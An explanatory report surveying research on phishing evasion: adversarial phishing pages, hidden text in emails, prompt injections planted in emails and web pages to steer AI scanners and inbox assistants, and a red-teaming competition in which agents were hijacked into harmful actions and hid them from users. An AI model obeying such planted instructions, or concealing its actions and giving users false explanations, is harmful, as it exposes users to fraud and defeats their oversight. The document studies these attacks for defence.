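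On the paper's numbers, a guardian as good as Claude would remove most or all of the attackers' profit. The pessimistic conclusion is reasonable for people who have only ordinary mail filters, which these emails had already got through. For people with a better guardian, it depends on whether that guardian still misses few emails once attackers adapt. The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that some models would and others would not.

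### What the text of an email leaves out

An AI guardian can miss a phishing email even when it reads the email correctly and there is no hidden text to mislead it. Heiding and colleagues observe that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, which the guardian can't determine from the text.

Litvak examined ten phishing emails that had got past three models despite instructions to look for other warning signs when the domains matched. On a second attempt, two of the models let nine of the ten through and the third let seven through. The models had no record of when a domain was registered or whether anyone had reported it, so they judged it by its name. GPT-4o-mini labelled one attacker's domain "established". The models also had no information about the recipient's colleagues, projects or suppliers, which made an invented meeting as plausible as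 a real one. The emails contained no request more alarming than to look at a proposal or some meeting notes. Any request for a password would come on the linked web page, which the models couldn't see.

The guardian can get these facts from other records, but not from reading the email more carefully. In *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026) give the language model a selection of the user's past genuine emails and current reputation data for the domains and links. A guardian with these records could notice an unfamiliar address, but the address wouldn't reveal a fraud sent from the supplier's own mailbox. The models in the 20-email test by Heiding and colleagues often advised confirming the request through a second channel before acting on it, which would suit such a case.

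## Phishing web pages that passed a detector and were then shown to people

Many phishing emails only deliver a link, and the theft happens on the web page behind it. The accounts clerk who clicks might land on a copy of Microsoft's login page and type in a password. Browsers and security companies run detectors on such pages, so the attacker may have to change the copy until it gets past a detector. The changes might also make the page less convincing to the clerk. The spear-phishing experiment couldn't measure this effect, because the researchers never tried to get their emails past Claude.

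For *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues ran two studies, each with 235 people in the United States. Every participant saw 15 screenshots, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and rated each from 1 (definitely phishing) to 6 (definitely legitimate). In both studies, seven of the pages were genuine. The other eight in the first study were ordinary phishing pages. In the second, four were phishing pages that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector, and four were phishing pages from the real web that had got past a commercial detector.

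### Pages altered in the laboratory

The researchers' detector was a random forest, a fairly simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It judged pages by features of their HTML, such as login forms, links and pop-ups. They trained it on most of a collection of 30,000 pages, half of them phishing, and tested it on the rest. It caught 98% of the phishing pages in the test, with 4% false alarms. The researchers then altered phishing pages from the same collection in four ways and kept only the altered pages that the detector passed.

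| Kind of phishing page | Detector it had passed | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 51% |
| Altered images, password box or background | Laboratory | 50% to 56%, depending on the kind |
| Added typing errors | Laboratory | 85% |
| Collected from the real web | Commercial | 63% |

Three of the four kinds of alteration deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did. None of the three differed significantly from it, but the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in effectiveness. With 235 ratings for each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way. By contrast, only 15% of participants took the pages with typing errors for genuine, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing.

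Even typing errors could help the attacker. If the detector misses 2% of ordinary phishing pages and 49% of people believe the ones they see, an ordinary page succeeds about once in 100 visits, assuming the two chances are unrelated. A misspelled page that has already passed the detector succeeds 15 times in 100, and a page with one of the other alterations succeeds 44 to 50 times. These figures leave out any altered pages that the detector caught. Against a detector this good, a change that always gets through helps the attacker as long as the page still fools more than one in fifty of the people it would otherwise have fooled. Any change that makes the page less believable still reduces the number of victims among those who see it.

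Participants' comments help explain why three of the alterations did little to make people more suspicious. Most people who correctly rejected a misspelled page and gave a reason mentioned the spelling, but hardly anyone mentioned the other alterations. Of 89 comments on pages with a changed background, three mentioned the background and 43 gave an unrelated reason for rejecting the page. A new background is a large and obvious change, unlike the tiny ones usual in research on altered photographs, but people who don't know what the page should look like have no reason to object to it.

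Participants who visited a brand's website at least sometimes were slightly less accurate on pages that used the brand's name than those who visited it less often. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence.

Yuan and colleagues told participants to look for phishing in order to measure people at their best. A clerk during a working day would probably notice less. The instruction makes the result for the three inconspicuous alterations more convincing, since people overlooked them even while searching for faults. But it may exaggerate how much typing errors help people spot phishing, since a less watchful reader could miss them. The screenshots also left out the web address, which might have led some participants to reject ordinary and altered pages alike.

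Everyone in the second study saw a misspelled page among the 15, and participants cited correct spelling or grammar as a reason for trusting a page in 26 comments. The misspelled pages may have made the other altered pages look better by comparison, which could have hidden a small loss of trust in them.

The more important limitation is the detector, a random forest that judges HTML features and never receives the page as a visitor sees it. A change can therefore move its score a long way without mattering to the visitor, so the legibility requirement should help the defender least here. The laboratory result shows that a page can evade this kind of detector and still fool people almost as well, but it doesn't show that the same is true for every detector.

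### Pages from the real web

The real-web pages came from a set of 100 that had got past a security company's detector in July 2022. Yuan and colleagues used the 28 that imitated one of the 15 brands in their study. Participants recognised 63% of them as phishing, 12 percentage points more than for ordinary phishing pages, so these pages fooled people less often.

The difference probably arises largely because the commercial detector measured visual similarity. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, which compares each page with the websites of the brands it protects. It sets aside the brands' own sites, then treats any other page that looks very much like one of them as phishing. It passes a page that looks like none of them as the harmless site of an unknown brand. Pages in between wait for staff to inspect them,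 and the system doesn't block them in the meantime.

Yuan and colleagues point out that such a system easily catches an exact copy of a login page. To get through, the attacker has to make the copy less like the original, which also makes it less convincing to visitors. This is an example of the legibility claim, since the pages most likely to fool a person are also the ones the detector is most likely to catch.

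*VisualPhishNet* (2019), which introduced a detector that compares screenshots, reports a much larger gap. Some of the phishing pages that the detector matched to the wrong website looked little like the sites they imitated. When people judged pages by appearance, 3% said they would trust the dissimilar pages, and 65% said they would trust the relatively similar ones. Being asked whether a page looks trustworthy makes people warier of both kinds of page.

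However, the gap of 12 percentage points is a poor measure of how much evading a detector reduces a page's ability to fool people. The real-web pages were not altered versions of the ordinary ones, and they imitated eight brands instead of 15. The statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between individual pages, so a few especially clumsy pages could account for part of the gap.

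Some of these attackers may also have been careless rather than evasive, since a detector that looks for good copies will miss bad ones even if their makers weren't trying to evade it. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages that had got past the system they describe, and found most of them poorly made. Participants' comments in the study by Yuan and colleagues fit this explanation. Only 9% of the comments on the 100 real-web pages mentioned the logo, while 22% mentioned the text and 18% the layout, although earlier researchers who examined the pages had thought that changes to the logo or company name helped many of them get past the detector.

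How well the detector protects people depends on which explanation is right. If passing the detector requires making a worse copy, it limits even skilled attackers. If the copies are bad because their makers were careless, a more careful attacker could pass the detector and still convince people.

Some good copies do pass the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had passed the commercial system and two genuine pages, without mentioning phishing. They chose the 18 to range from crude to nearly perfect. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4. A close copy of Instagram's login page averaged 4.8, and a crude imitation of Netflix about 3.

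The wording avoided arousing suspicion, but it makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone might agree that a page shows Netflix without being willing to type in a password. The study also didn't include ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it can't show how much evading the detector reduced these attackers' ability to fool people, only that the reduction was small for some of them.

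Good copies can get past a similarity detector partly because of where the company sets the threshold. Draganovic and colleagues explain that companies set their detectors to keep false alarms low, and that one company's detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in a month. The laboratory detector's 4% false-alarm rate would block one genuine page in 25, which few people would tolerate in a browser. At a threshold people would accept, a copy may need to differ only a little from the original to get through.

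### Detectors that work out which brand a page imitates

Newer detectors try to recognise the brand even when the copy is imperfect, then check whether the web address belongs to that brand. Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues tested two such detectors in *From ML to LLM* (2024). Phishpedia finds the logo in a screenshot and compares it with a stored list. The other asks a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to name the brand in the screenshot and then judge whether the address matches.

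The researchers made their own test pages by adding signs of phishing, including altered logos, to genuine pages. Phishpedia caught 82% of ordinary phishing pages but only 40% of the altered ones, while the language model caught 97% of the ordinary pages and 80% of the altered ones. The language model was far better than Phishpedia at detecting phishing when the changes left a logo recognisable to a person.

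Kulkarni and colleagues also showed pages made in this way to 52 students and IT professionals, with the web address hidden. On average, participants judged about 48% of the altered pages to be genuine. This is close to the 49% for ordinary phishing in the study by Yuan and colleagues, but the pages and participants were different. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't include unaltered phishing pages or restrict the test to pages that a detector had missed. Their experiment shows that altered pages can fool many people and that some get past a language model, but not how often the same page does both.

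When a detector checks a page's brand against its address, the attacker's need to persuade people helps the defender. A page that imitates Yahoo has to make visitors think of Yahoo, and the detector can use the same cues to identify the brand. It then needs to know only the address of Yahoo's real website. The attacker can't remove those cues without losing the victim, just as a scammer can't leave the account number off a fake invoice.

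The advantage disappears if the detector gets that fact wrong. In one of its misses, Gemini correctly named Yahoo as the brand but accepted a look-alike address as Yahoo's own. An attacker who exploits this mistake doesn't have to make the page look any worse, and many visitors don't check the address. A list of the brand's real addresses would be more reliable than the detector's own judgment.

Content that visitors are unlikely to notice can also mislead detectors of this kind. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, found that it can mislead even state-of-the-art language models, so an attacker may not have to make a page less persuasive to evade detection.

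Researchers disagree about how much the risk of visitors noticing a change deters attackers. *PhishAgent* (2024), which describes a detector that uses both HTML and screenshots, says that attacks on a page's visible parts are less common because people can see them. But Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, found that one way real phishing pages got past detectors was through simple visible changes to logos. They tested seven detectors using a collection of 451,000 real pages, and most did much worse than their developers had reported on curated collections. Ji and colleagues didn't show the pages to people, but the laboratory results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that a visible change puts people off only if it looks like a mistake a real company wouldn't make, such as a misspelling.

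An attacker may not need to evade detection for long, because a convincing page could do much of its damage before most security products block it. Kulkarni and colleagues put eight of their altered pages online and checked them daily for nine days against 96 security products. On the first day, one product flagged one page. By the third day, 18 products had flagged the imitation of Microsoft and 16 the imitation of Yahoo, and after that the numbers hardly changed. The test was small, but a delay of even a day could matter, since the average phishing site lasts 2.25 days according to research the paper cites.

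## Phishing text that people and filters read differently

A login page full of typing errors may get past a detector, but most visitors will notice the errors. Attackers can avoid this problem by making changes that people can't see. Emails leave plenty of room for such changes, because an email file can contain formatting code, alternative versions of the message and other material that the mail program never displays. A fraudster can therefore write a legible message to persuade an accounts clerk and add hidden text, which needn't be legible, to sway a filter that works from the raw text.

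### How often the two texts differ

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that French users reported in 2024, comparing each email's source code with what common mail programs displayed. In 47% of the emails, the sender had put the main text into a picture, where a person can read it but a filter that processes only text finds almost nothing. In 21%, the sender abused a feature that lets an email contain two versions of its message. The formatted version, which mail programs normally display, contained the lure, while the plain version contained harmless text for filters that checked only that version. Senders hid meaningful text, such as news articles or Wikipedia passages, in 15% of the emails, and long strings of random characters also in 15%. The percentages overlap because some emails combined several of these tricks.

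Dalmiere and colleagues also compared the tricks with the emails' scores from SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter that gives higher scores to more suspicious emails. Emails with their text in a picture tended to get lower scores, but badly formed code was associated with higher ones, so some disguises may backfire. The emails also differed in other ways, so the disguises may not have caused the differences in scores.

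In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. They describe invisible text as routine in phishing, and removed it to analyse what the recipient sees. They also found that senders often move the deception out of the message text. Emails with a PDF attached had much shorter messages because the deception was in the PDF. A filter that checks only the message text therefore has little to judge in these emails. Almost two-thirds of the PDFs were invoices in a private company's name that asked the recipient to make contact offline, for example by phone. Using a historical collection for comparison, Park and colleagues found that the share of invoice-themed phishing that asked for offline contact rose from 7% in 2015 to 47% in 2025.

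Hiding harmless text updates an old trick. In the 2004 experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, adding innocent words got every spam email past the ordinary filter. If the words are invisible, senders can add as many as they like without putting off the reader. Barracuda, which sells email security, reports the largest recent count in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026). It detected more than a million such emails between April and July 2026. The visible text offered expiring reward points or gift cards, and the hidden text contained stories, small talk or project notes. AI can write this filler for almost nothing, so every email can be different.

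Barracuda doesn't report how many of the million emails sent got through. Sublime Security, another email security company, told IT Brew that it had found a few dozen unique cases in one week. One email it has described contained an entire romance novel in type too small to see. Sublime had not seen the trick work, although its engineer could imagine a situation in which it would.

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* demonstrates how hidden text could mislead a filter that asks a small language model, GPT-4o mini, what an email is for. When the model received the full source code of a phishing email about an expiring password, it correctly described the email as a request for action. Adding a little hidden text changed its answer to scheduling a meeting. One example can't show how often this would happen, or whether stronger models would make the same mistake.

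### The campaign that split words for filters

In September 2026, Microsoft reported a very large email campaign offering business loans and credit lines. The sender had inserted a character that mail programs don't display into words such as "funding". Recipients saw an ordinary word, but a filter searching the raw text for that word would not find it. The extra character can also cause trouble for machine-learning filters, because many of them first divide text into familiar words and fragments, and it turns one familiar word into several unusual pieces.

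Microsoft found the campaign while searching its customers' mail for instructions to AI systems hidden with these characters, a technique that security researchers had made well known. The attacker had instead used the characters to make visible words harder for software to recognise, and the emails that Microsoft sampled from the campaign contained no hidden instructions.

The number of emails containing the characters rose from about 21,000 on Sunday, 8 February 2026, to over 1.3 million the next day. The campaign later paused almost completely at weekends, but the return of weekday mail doesn't fully explain the jump, because the count had been low throughout the previous week as well. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Weekday numbers had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May. The broader campaign began months before the characters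 appeared and continued after the attacker largely stopped using them.

According to Microsoft, other layers of its Defender filter caught over 99% of the emails without having to detect the characters. These layers used evidence such as the reputation of the sender and the links, or signs that an email was imitating a known brand. In the campaign's first phase, weekday totals ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million emails. If the 99% figure held each weekday, these layers missed at most about 10,000 emails on the lowest-volume weekday and 23,700 on the peak day.

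Microsoft doesn't say how many recipients replied or lost money, so the 23,700 emails are not a count of victims. Some or all of them may never have reached an inbox, because the 99% leaves out emails that Defender flagged only for containing the characters. Many recipients of the rest would have ignored the offer or recognised it as a fraud, and one person may have received several. Some of the flagged emails could also have reached people, because Defender may respond to a suspicious email with only a notice.

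Microsoft sells the filter and so has an interest in reporting a high percentage, which outsiders can't check. The percentage also doesn't show whether the invisible characters helped the attacker. To find out, Microsoft would have had to run the same emails through the filter with the characters removed. If the other layers had then flagged 99.9% of them (an invented figure), the characters would have raised the number of misses on the peak day tenfold, from about 2,400 to 23,700, even though the filter still caught 99%.

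The attacker sent nearly all of the campaign's emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, which made them look more like normal marketing. ActiveCampaign compared emails with and without the invisible characters on its own moderation system. It told Microsoft that the system gave both versions the same verdict and treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious. This suggests that the characters were not what got the emails through the platform, but it is limited reassurance because millions of the emails still got through.

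The 99% figure also doesn't measure how much the legibility requirement helped, because a sender's bad reputation counts against an email whether or not anyone can read it, and Microsoft doesn't give separate figures for the layers that depend on the email's content. But the need to be believed probably did help Microsoft identify the campaign. The attacker used hundreds of disposable web domains, and because they all had to sound like lenders, the choice of names was much narrower. The 20 busiest domains on 9 February used only 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "funding". Domains of this type accounted for about 96% of the emails that Microsoft's search found, and the repeated vocabulary made them easy to group.

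### Giving the guardian what the person sees

The simplest defence against split words is normalisation. Microsoft advises removing invisible characters before a filter checks the wording, which makes "funding" a single word again. This takes little effort and doesn't change the text the reader sees.

Text hidden by formatting is harder to remove, because there are many ways to hide it. Barracuda found that senders use several at once, so that the text stays hidden unless a security tool recognises all of them. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), the software developer Apollo Raines recommends that every vendor remove hidden content, but calls the effort "an arms race" in which each new trick opens another hole.

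A filter can avoid most of this contest by reading a picture of the message. It displays the email as a mail program would, takes a picture and extracts the words with text-recognition software. Text that doesn't appear in the picture can't affect the verdict, however the sender hid it. The method also recovers words that the sender has put into an image, as in almost half of the emails that Dalmiere and colleagues examined. Microsoft says Defender can do this.

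The main drawback of text recognition is the computing power needed to run it on every email. Dalmiere and colleagues add that poor image quality, busy backgrounds, unusual fonts and deliberately distorted text can cause recognition errors. None of their 386 emails contained distorted text, but senders have little reason to distort it while many filters don't read images at all.

Text recognition can also fail on letters that people read easily. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) explains that text recognition removes invisible characters and handles some near-identical letters, but has trouble when a sender replaces letters with symbols that look only roughly similar. The software records each symbol literally, while a person works out the intended word. The software is also poor at telling a heavily altered word from nonsense.

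This weakness is less useful to a fraudster than an invisible character, because the clerk also sees the odd symbols and may wonder why a supplier would write that way. Once the guardian works from a picture of the email, the clerk can see most changes that could mislead it, so the legibility requirement applies to them again. Some difference remains because the picture includes small print that people don't bother to read. The picture also omits the phone call or web page where the rest of the fraud takes place.

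A filter can also treat hidden text as a warning sign. Microsoft considers the invisible characters used in the campaign a strong warning sign because ordinary mail rarely contains them. Its first search produced false alarms on emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining emails were harmless, such as messages that security researchers had forwarded or sent as tests. Most of the 21,000 detections on a quiet day like 8 February were therefore probably false alarms, though 21,000 is a small number for a service of Microsoft's size. During the campaign, nearly all detections were correct because the attacker was sending so many emails.

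Cisco Talos monitored hidden text in email from March 2024 to July 2025 and found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate email. But marketing emails often include invisible images that record whether someone has opened them, and some emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers, only one of which appears. A filter that blocked every email with hidden content would stop many newsletters. Paragraphs of hidden text unrelated to the visible message are better evidence of an attack.

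These two defences can conflict. If software removes the hidden text before the filter judges the email, the filter loses the evidence that someone tried to hide it. The software can avoid this by recording what it removes. Attackers then have a reason not to hide text, because doing so makes the filter more likely to flag the email. Microsoft doesn't explain why the attacker it describes largely stopped using the characters in May.

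### Emails that also instruct an AI assistant

Hidden text in an email can also contain instructions for an AI system that processes it, which is indirect prompt injection. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 with a supposed bill from Booking.com. The visible text was meant to get the recipient to open an attachment that exploited a flaw in Windows. The hidden text instructed any language model checking the email to classify it as harmless, and supplied a favourable risk assessment. The security company StrongestLayer found the email. The article gives no success rate for the attack.

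In October 2026, Barracuda described emails with hidden instructions for a different AI system, the assistant that summarises a person's inbox. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the person received what looked like ordinary internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and its password. The password protection made the attachment harder for security software to inspect. If the person ignored the email, the hidden instructions could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent.

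In another Barracuda example, which closely resembles the fake invoice, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add changing a supplier's payment details to its summary as an urgent task. A clerk who had ignored the email could then find the same request on a to-do list. Arntz describes this as an attempt to turn the attacker's request into the assistant's recommendation.

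This gives the attacker a way to get the lure past the mail filter. The filter inspects the email before the assistant writes the sentence that persuades the clerk, so that sentence isn't in the visible email. The assistant's version may also be more convincing than the attacker's own. Raines thinks people have learned to distrust emails but not their AI assistants. That's plausible, but neither report tested whether people are more likely to act on a request when it comes from an assistant.

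Even an assistant that rarely follows hidden instructions could make such a fraud much more successful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of clerks act on the email itself, that the assistant passes on the false task 4% of the time, and that half of the clerks who receive the task carry it out. The assistant then adds another 0.98 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 2% of clerks, which nearly doubles the number of victims. It would add fewer if some clerks didn't use an assistant or if some assistants didn't receive the hidden text. Arntz notes that whether an assistant receives the text depends on how each tool prepares the email for its model.

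There is little evidence of how often these attacks occur or succeed. Mascellino reports that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it described was, and neither he nor Arntz gives a success rate. The attack is possible in principle, since IT Brew reported in July 2025 that hidden text had caused an email-summary feature to show a false security alert. That does not establish whether users would notice that someone had hijacked their assistant.

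Barracuda recommends removing hidden content before an email reaches any AI system, checking the assistant's output and requiring human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. Approval won't help much if it comes from the same clerk who has just read the assistant's recommendation. Calling the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email would be more useful, because neither the email nor the assistant can influence the answer.

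### Hidden instructions on web pages

Better figures exist for the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the results to exclude matches such as tutorials. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to almost 15,400. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases would have missed unusual wordings, many injections in other languages and any instructions inside images.

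Few of these injections were related to fraud. More than half tried to make an AI system produce garbage or otherwise malfunction, and nearly four-fifths of all the injections came from the websites' own operators. Many operators wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to find out whether a visitor was an AI. About 1,500 injections tried to improve someone's reputation, for example by demanding a positive review, and only 13 tried to extract confidential information.

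As with the emails, people generally can't see the injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or technical headers that accompany the page. Including those hidden by the page's formatting, 87% were invisible. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 as visible to an ordinary visitor.

They then tested whether language models would follow the injections. They chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four forms. That made 5,200 runs, or 1,300 per form.

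| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the plain-text injections. The average for all 13 models was 3.9%, which is the fair figure to compare with the other three forms.

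The models did worst with plain text, the simplest form of the page, but this doesn't necessarily count against normalisation, because the plain text was not what a visitor would see. Khodayari and colleagues produced it by removing the code, which left in place any text that the code was hiding. A hidden sentence then looks just like the visible sentences around it. The HTML also contains the formatting that hides the sentence, which gives the model a reason to treat that sentence differently.

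Some of the rates are low partly because HTML and full responses are long, and some models failed on pages that exceeded the amount of text they could process. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. But the small models were the most likely both to fail on long pages and to follow injections, so the failures may have removed many of the runs in which the injection would have worked. The snapshot avoids most of this problem, since it had few failures and the models still followed only 1.1% of the injections. However, software makes the snapshot from the displayed page, so it may have left out some of the hidden text.

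Software that normalises a message should first use the formatting, or a picture of the page, to work out what a person can see, then remove the hidden text, and only then convert what remains to plain text. Removing the code first destroys the evidence of what was hidden, so an email filter or assistant that does this could be more vulnerable to the attack than one that receives the original code.

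Leaving the code in place and relying on the model to detect hidden text is not a safe alternative. In the Cisco Talos demonstration, hidden text misled GPT-4o mini even though it had the full source code. Most of the injections in the web survey were also fixed phrases not tailored to a particular model, so an adaptive attacker might do better. In six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues, the model recognised the malicious instruction but complied anyway.

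## Hijacked AI agents whose users must not notice

The models that followed hidden instructions on web pages were only writing summaries. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser, can do more damage. Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, and an instruction hidden in one message makes it change a supplier's bank details in the firm's records. If the agent mentions the change when it reports back, the clerk can undo it before the next payment. So the attacker needs the agent to make the change without mentioning it.

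Like the fake invoice, this attack must meet two requirements, but they restrict the attacker differently. The invoice is a single text, whereas the hijacking involves an instruction written by the attacker and a report written by the agent. Concealment limits only what the agent may put in the report, so the instruction can be as strange as the attacker likes. The hijacking also succeeds if the user does nothing, whereas a fake invoice needs the clerk to act on it.

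Some attackers don't need concealment. If the agent has already sent confidential files to a stranger, alerting the user a minute later won't recover them.

### A competition that required both

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for prizes totalling $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

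In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or home automation. In 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had an ordinary task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the attacker to bring about. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its answer.

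Most scenarios had two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. The criteria always included concealment and sometimes included giving the user a false explanation. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The second test isn't enough alone, because an agent that ignores the attack also writes a response with nothing suspicious in it. In one attempt, the attacker wanted the agent to buy three packs of coffee instead of one. The agent bought one pack and reported nothing odd, so the attack passed the second test but failed the first.

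In most of the 41 scenarios in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), an attack counted as a success only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user. Dziemian states this requirement without exceptions, but seven scenarios used only the program to judge success, so an attack there could count even if the agent told the user everything. Another two used only the language model.

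### What concealment cost the attackers

Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful action ($a$) and the share of those that also passed the second test ($c$). The success rate is $a \times c$. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is about 0.16 × 0.53, or 8.5%, the highest rate in the competition. For the three Claude models, $a$ can be calculated by dividing the success rate by $c$.

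| Model | Carried out the harmful action | Of those, passed the second test | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Without the second test, the same attempts would have succeeded about twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four times as often against Claude Opus 4.5. The second test accounted for more of Opus's advantage over Haiku than the first did. Opus carried out the harmful action about two-thirds as often as Haiku, and when it did, the attack was just over half as likely to pass the second test.

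These figures only roughly measure how much harder concealment made the attacks. They may overstate the added difficulty, because an agent could fail the second test without revealing anything, for example by saying nothing about the action when the scenario required a false explanation.

The figures may also understate it. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and submitted only about a quarter. They had little reason to submit an attempt if the agent had carried out the action and then admitted it. If the judges scored only the submitted attempts, many such cases would be missing from the figures.

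The participants were also trying to meet both requirements at once, and their attacks might have produced the harmful action more often if they could have ignored concealment. To measure that, the organisers would have needed a second group without the concealment requirement. Gray Swan had run an earlier contest without it, with success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, but that contest used different models and scenarios, so comparing the two sets of rates can't show how much the requirement affected success. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, found a similar trade-off when attackers hide the planted text itself. Instructions that blended into the surrounding material were harder to spot but often less effective.

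For an attacker who wants the agent to leak files or send money, hiding the action from the user matters less than getting the agent to carry it out. The competition counted an attack as a failure if the agent carried out the harmful action and then told the user, even though the money might already be gone. For irreversible harm, the 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2% for Opus 4.5 are therefore better guides than 8.5% and 0.5%.

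### How far the rates apply outside the competition

A language model stood in for the user in the competition, so no person was deceived. The organisers chose the pass mark of 7 based on earlier contests and didn't tune it on this one. A busy user might miss an admission in the middle of a long response, and an attentive one might wonder why an expected email wasn't in the summary. Many agents keep a record of their actions that the user can open. Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complex for people to check effectively, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

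The attackers knew more than real ones usually would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any separate filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. An attacker who can keep talking to the agent might do better. VentureBeat reports that in a separate test of GPT-5.2, the success rate of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when they continued over several turns, though that is a different kind of attack.

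Some of the scenarios were also artificial. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in the tool scenarios, 3.1% in the computer-use scenarios and 2.5% in the coding scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lowest because those conversations came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the material used in the models' safety training. If so, more realistic versions of the other scenarios might have been harder to attack.

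Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning might have helped them resist, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it and was still the most vulnerable model. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. In later tests by Anthropic, reasoning cut the attacks' success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 3.6% to 0.2% in computer-use tasks. But in coding tasks with a stronger attacker, the rate was 91% with reasoning and 85% without.

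About 50 people also accounted for 88% of the activity, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model, although an attack that works once may fail the next time. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact rates because the organisers disguised the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher rates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account by the US government's centre for AI standards, likewise emphasises the sharp differences between models, which could help organisations choose a model.

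### Why it matters that successes kept pace with attempts

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes would have become rarer if the attackers had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses. After 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, there was no sign that another 12,000 would succeed less often.

If the success rate stays steady, an attacker can make up for a low chance of success by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, eight would be enough. Concealment cut success rates to between a half and a quarter of what they would otherwise have been, so an attacker would need about two to four times as many attempts. That is a small obstacle if attempts take almost no money or effort.

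But the chance of success varied between scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and failed in the other 24. If they had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, with a 0.5% chance of success each time, they would have failed in only about seven. Some scenarios were evidently much safer than others, and an attacker who keeps trying on a safe one may never succeed.

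A separate Gray Swan test shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks beat the model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be over 99%, so persistence helps the attacker a great deal, but less than independence would predict.

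The steady rate may also reflect variations on earlier attacks rather than new weaknesses, since the organisers removed only exact copies. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Reuse makes no difference to the victim, but it may help developers, because a defence against that template would stop many attacks.

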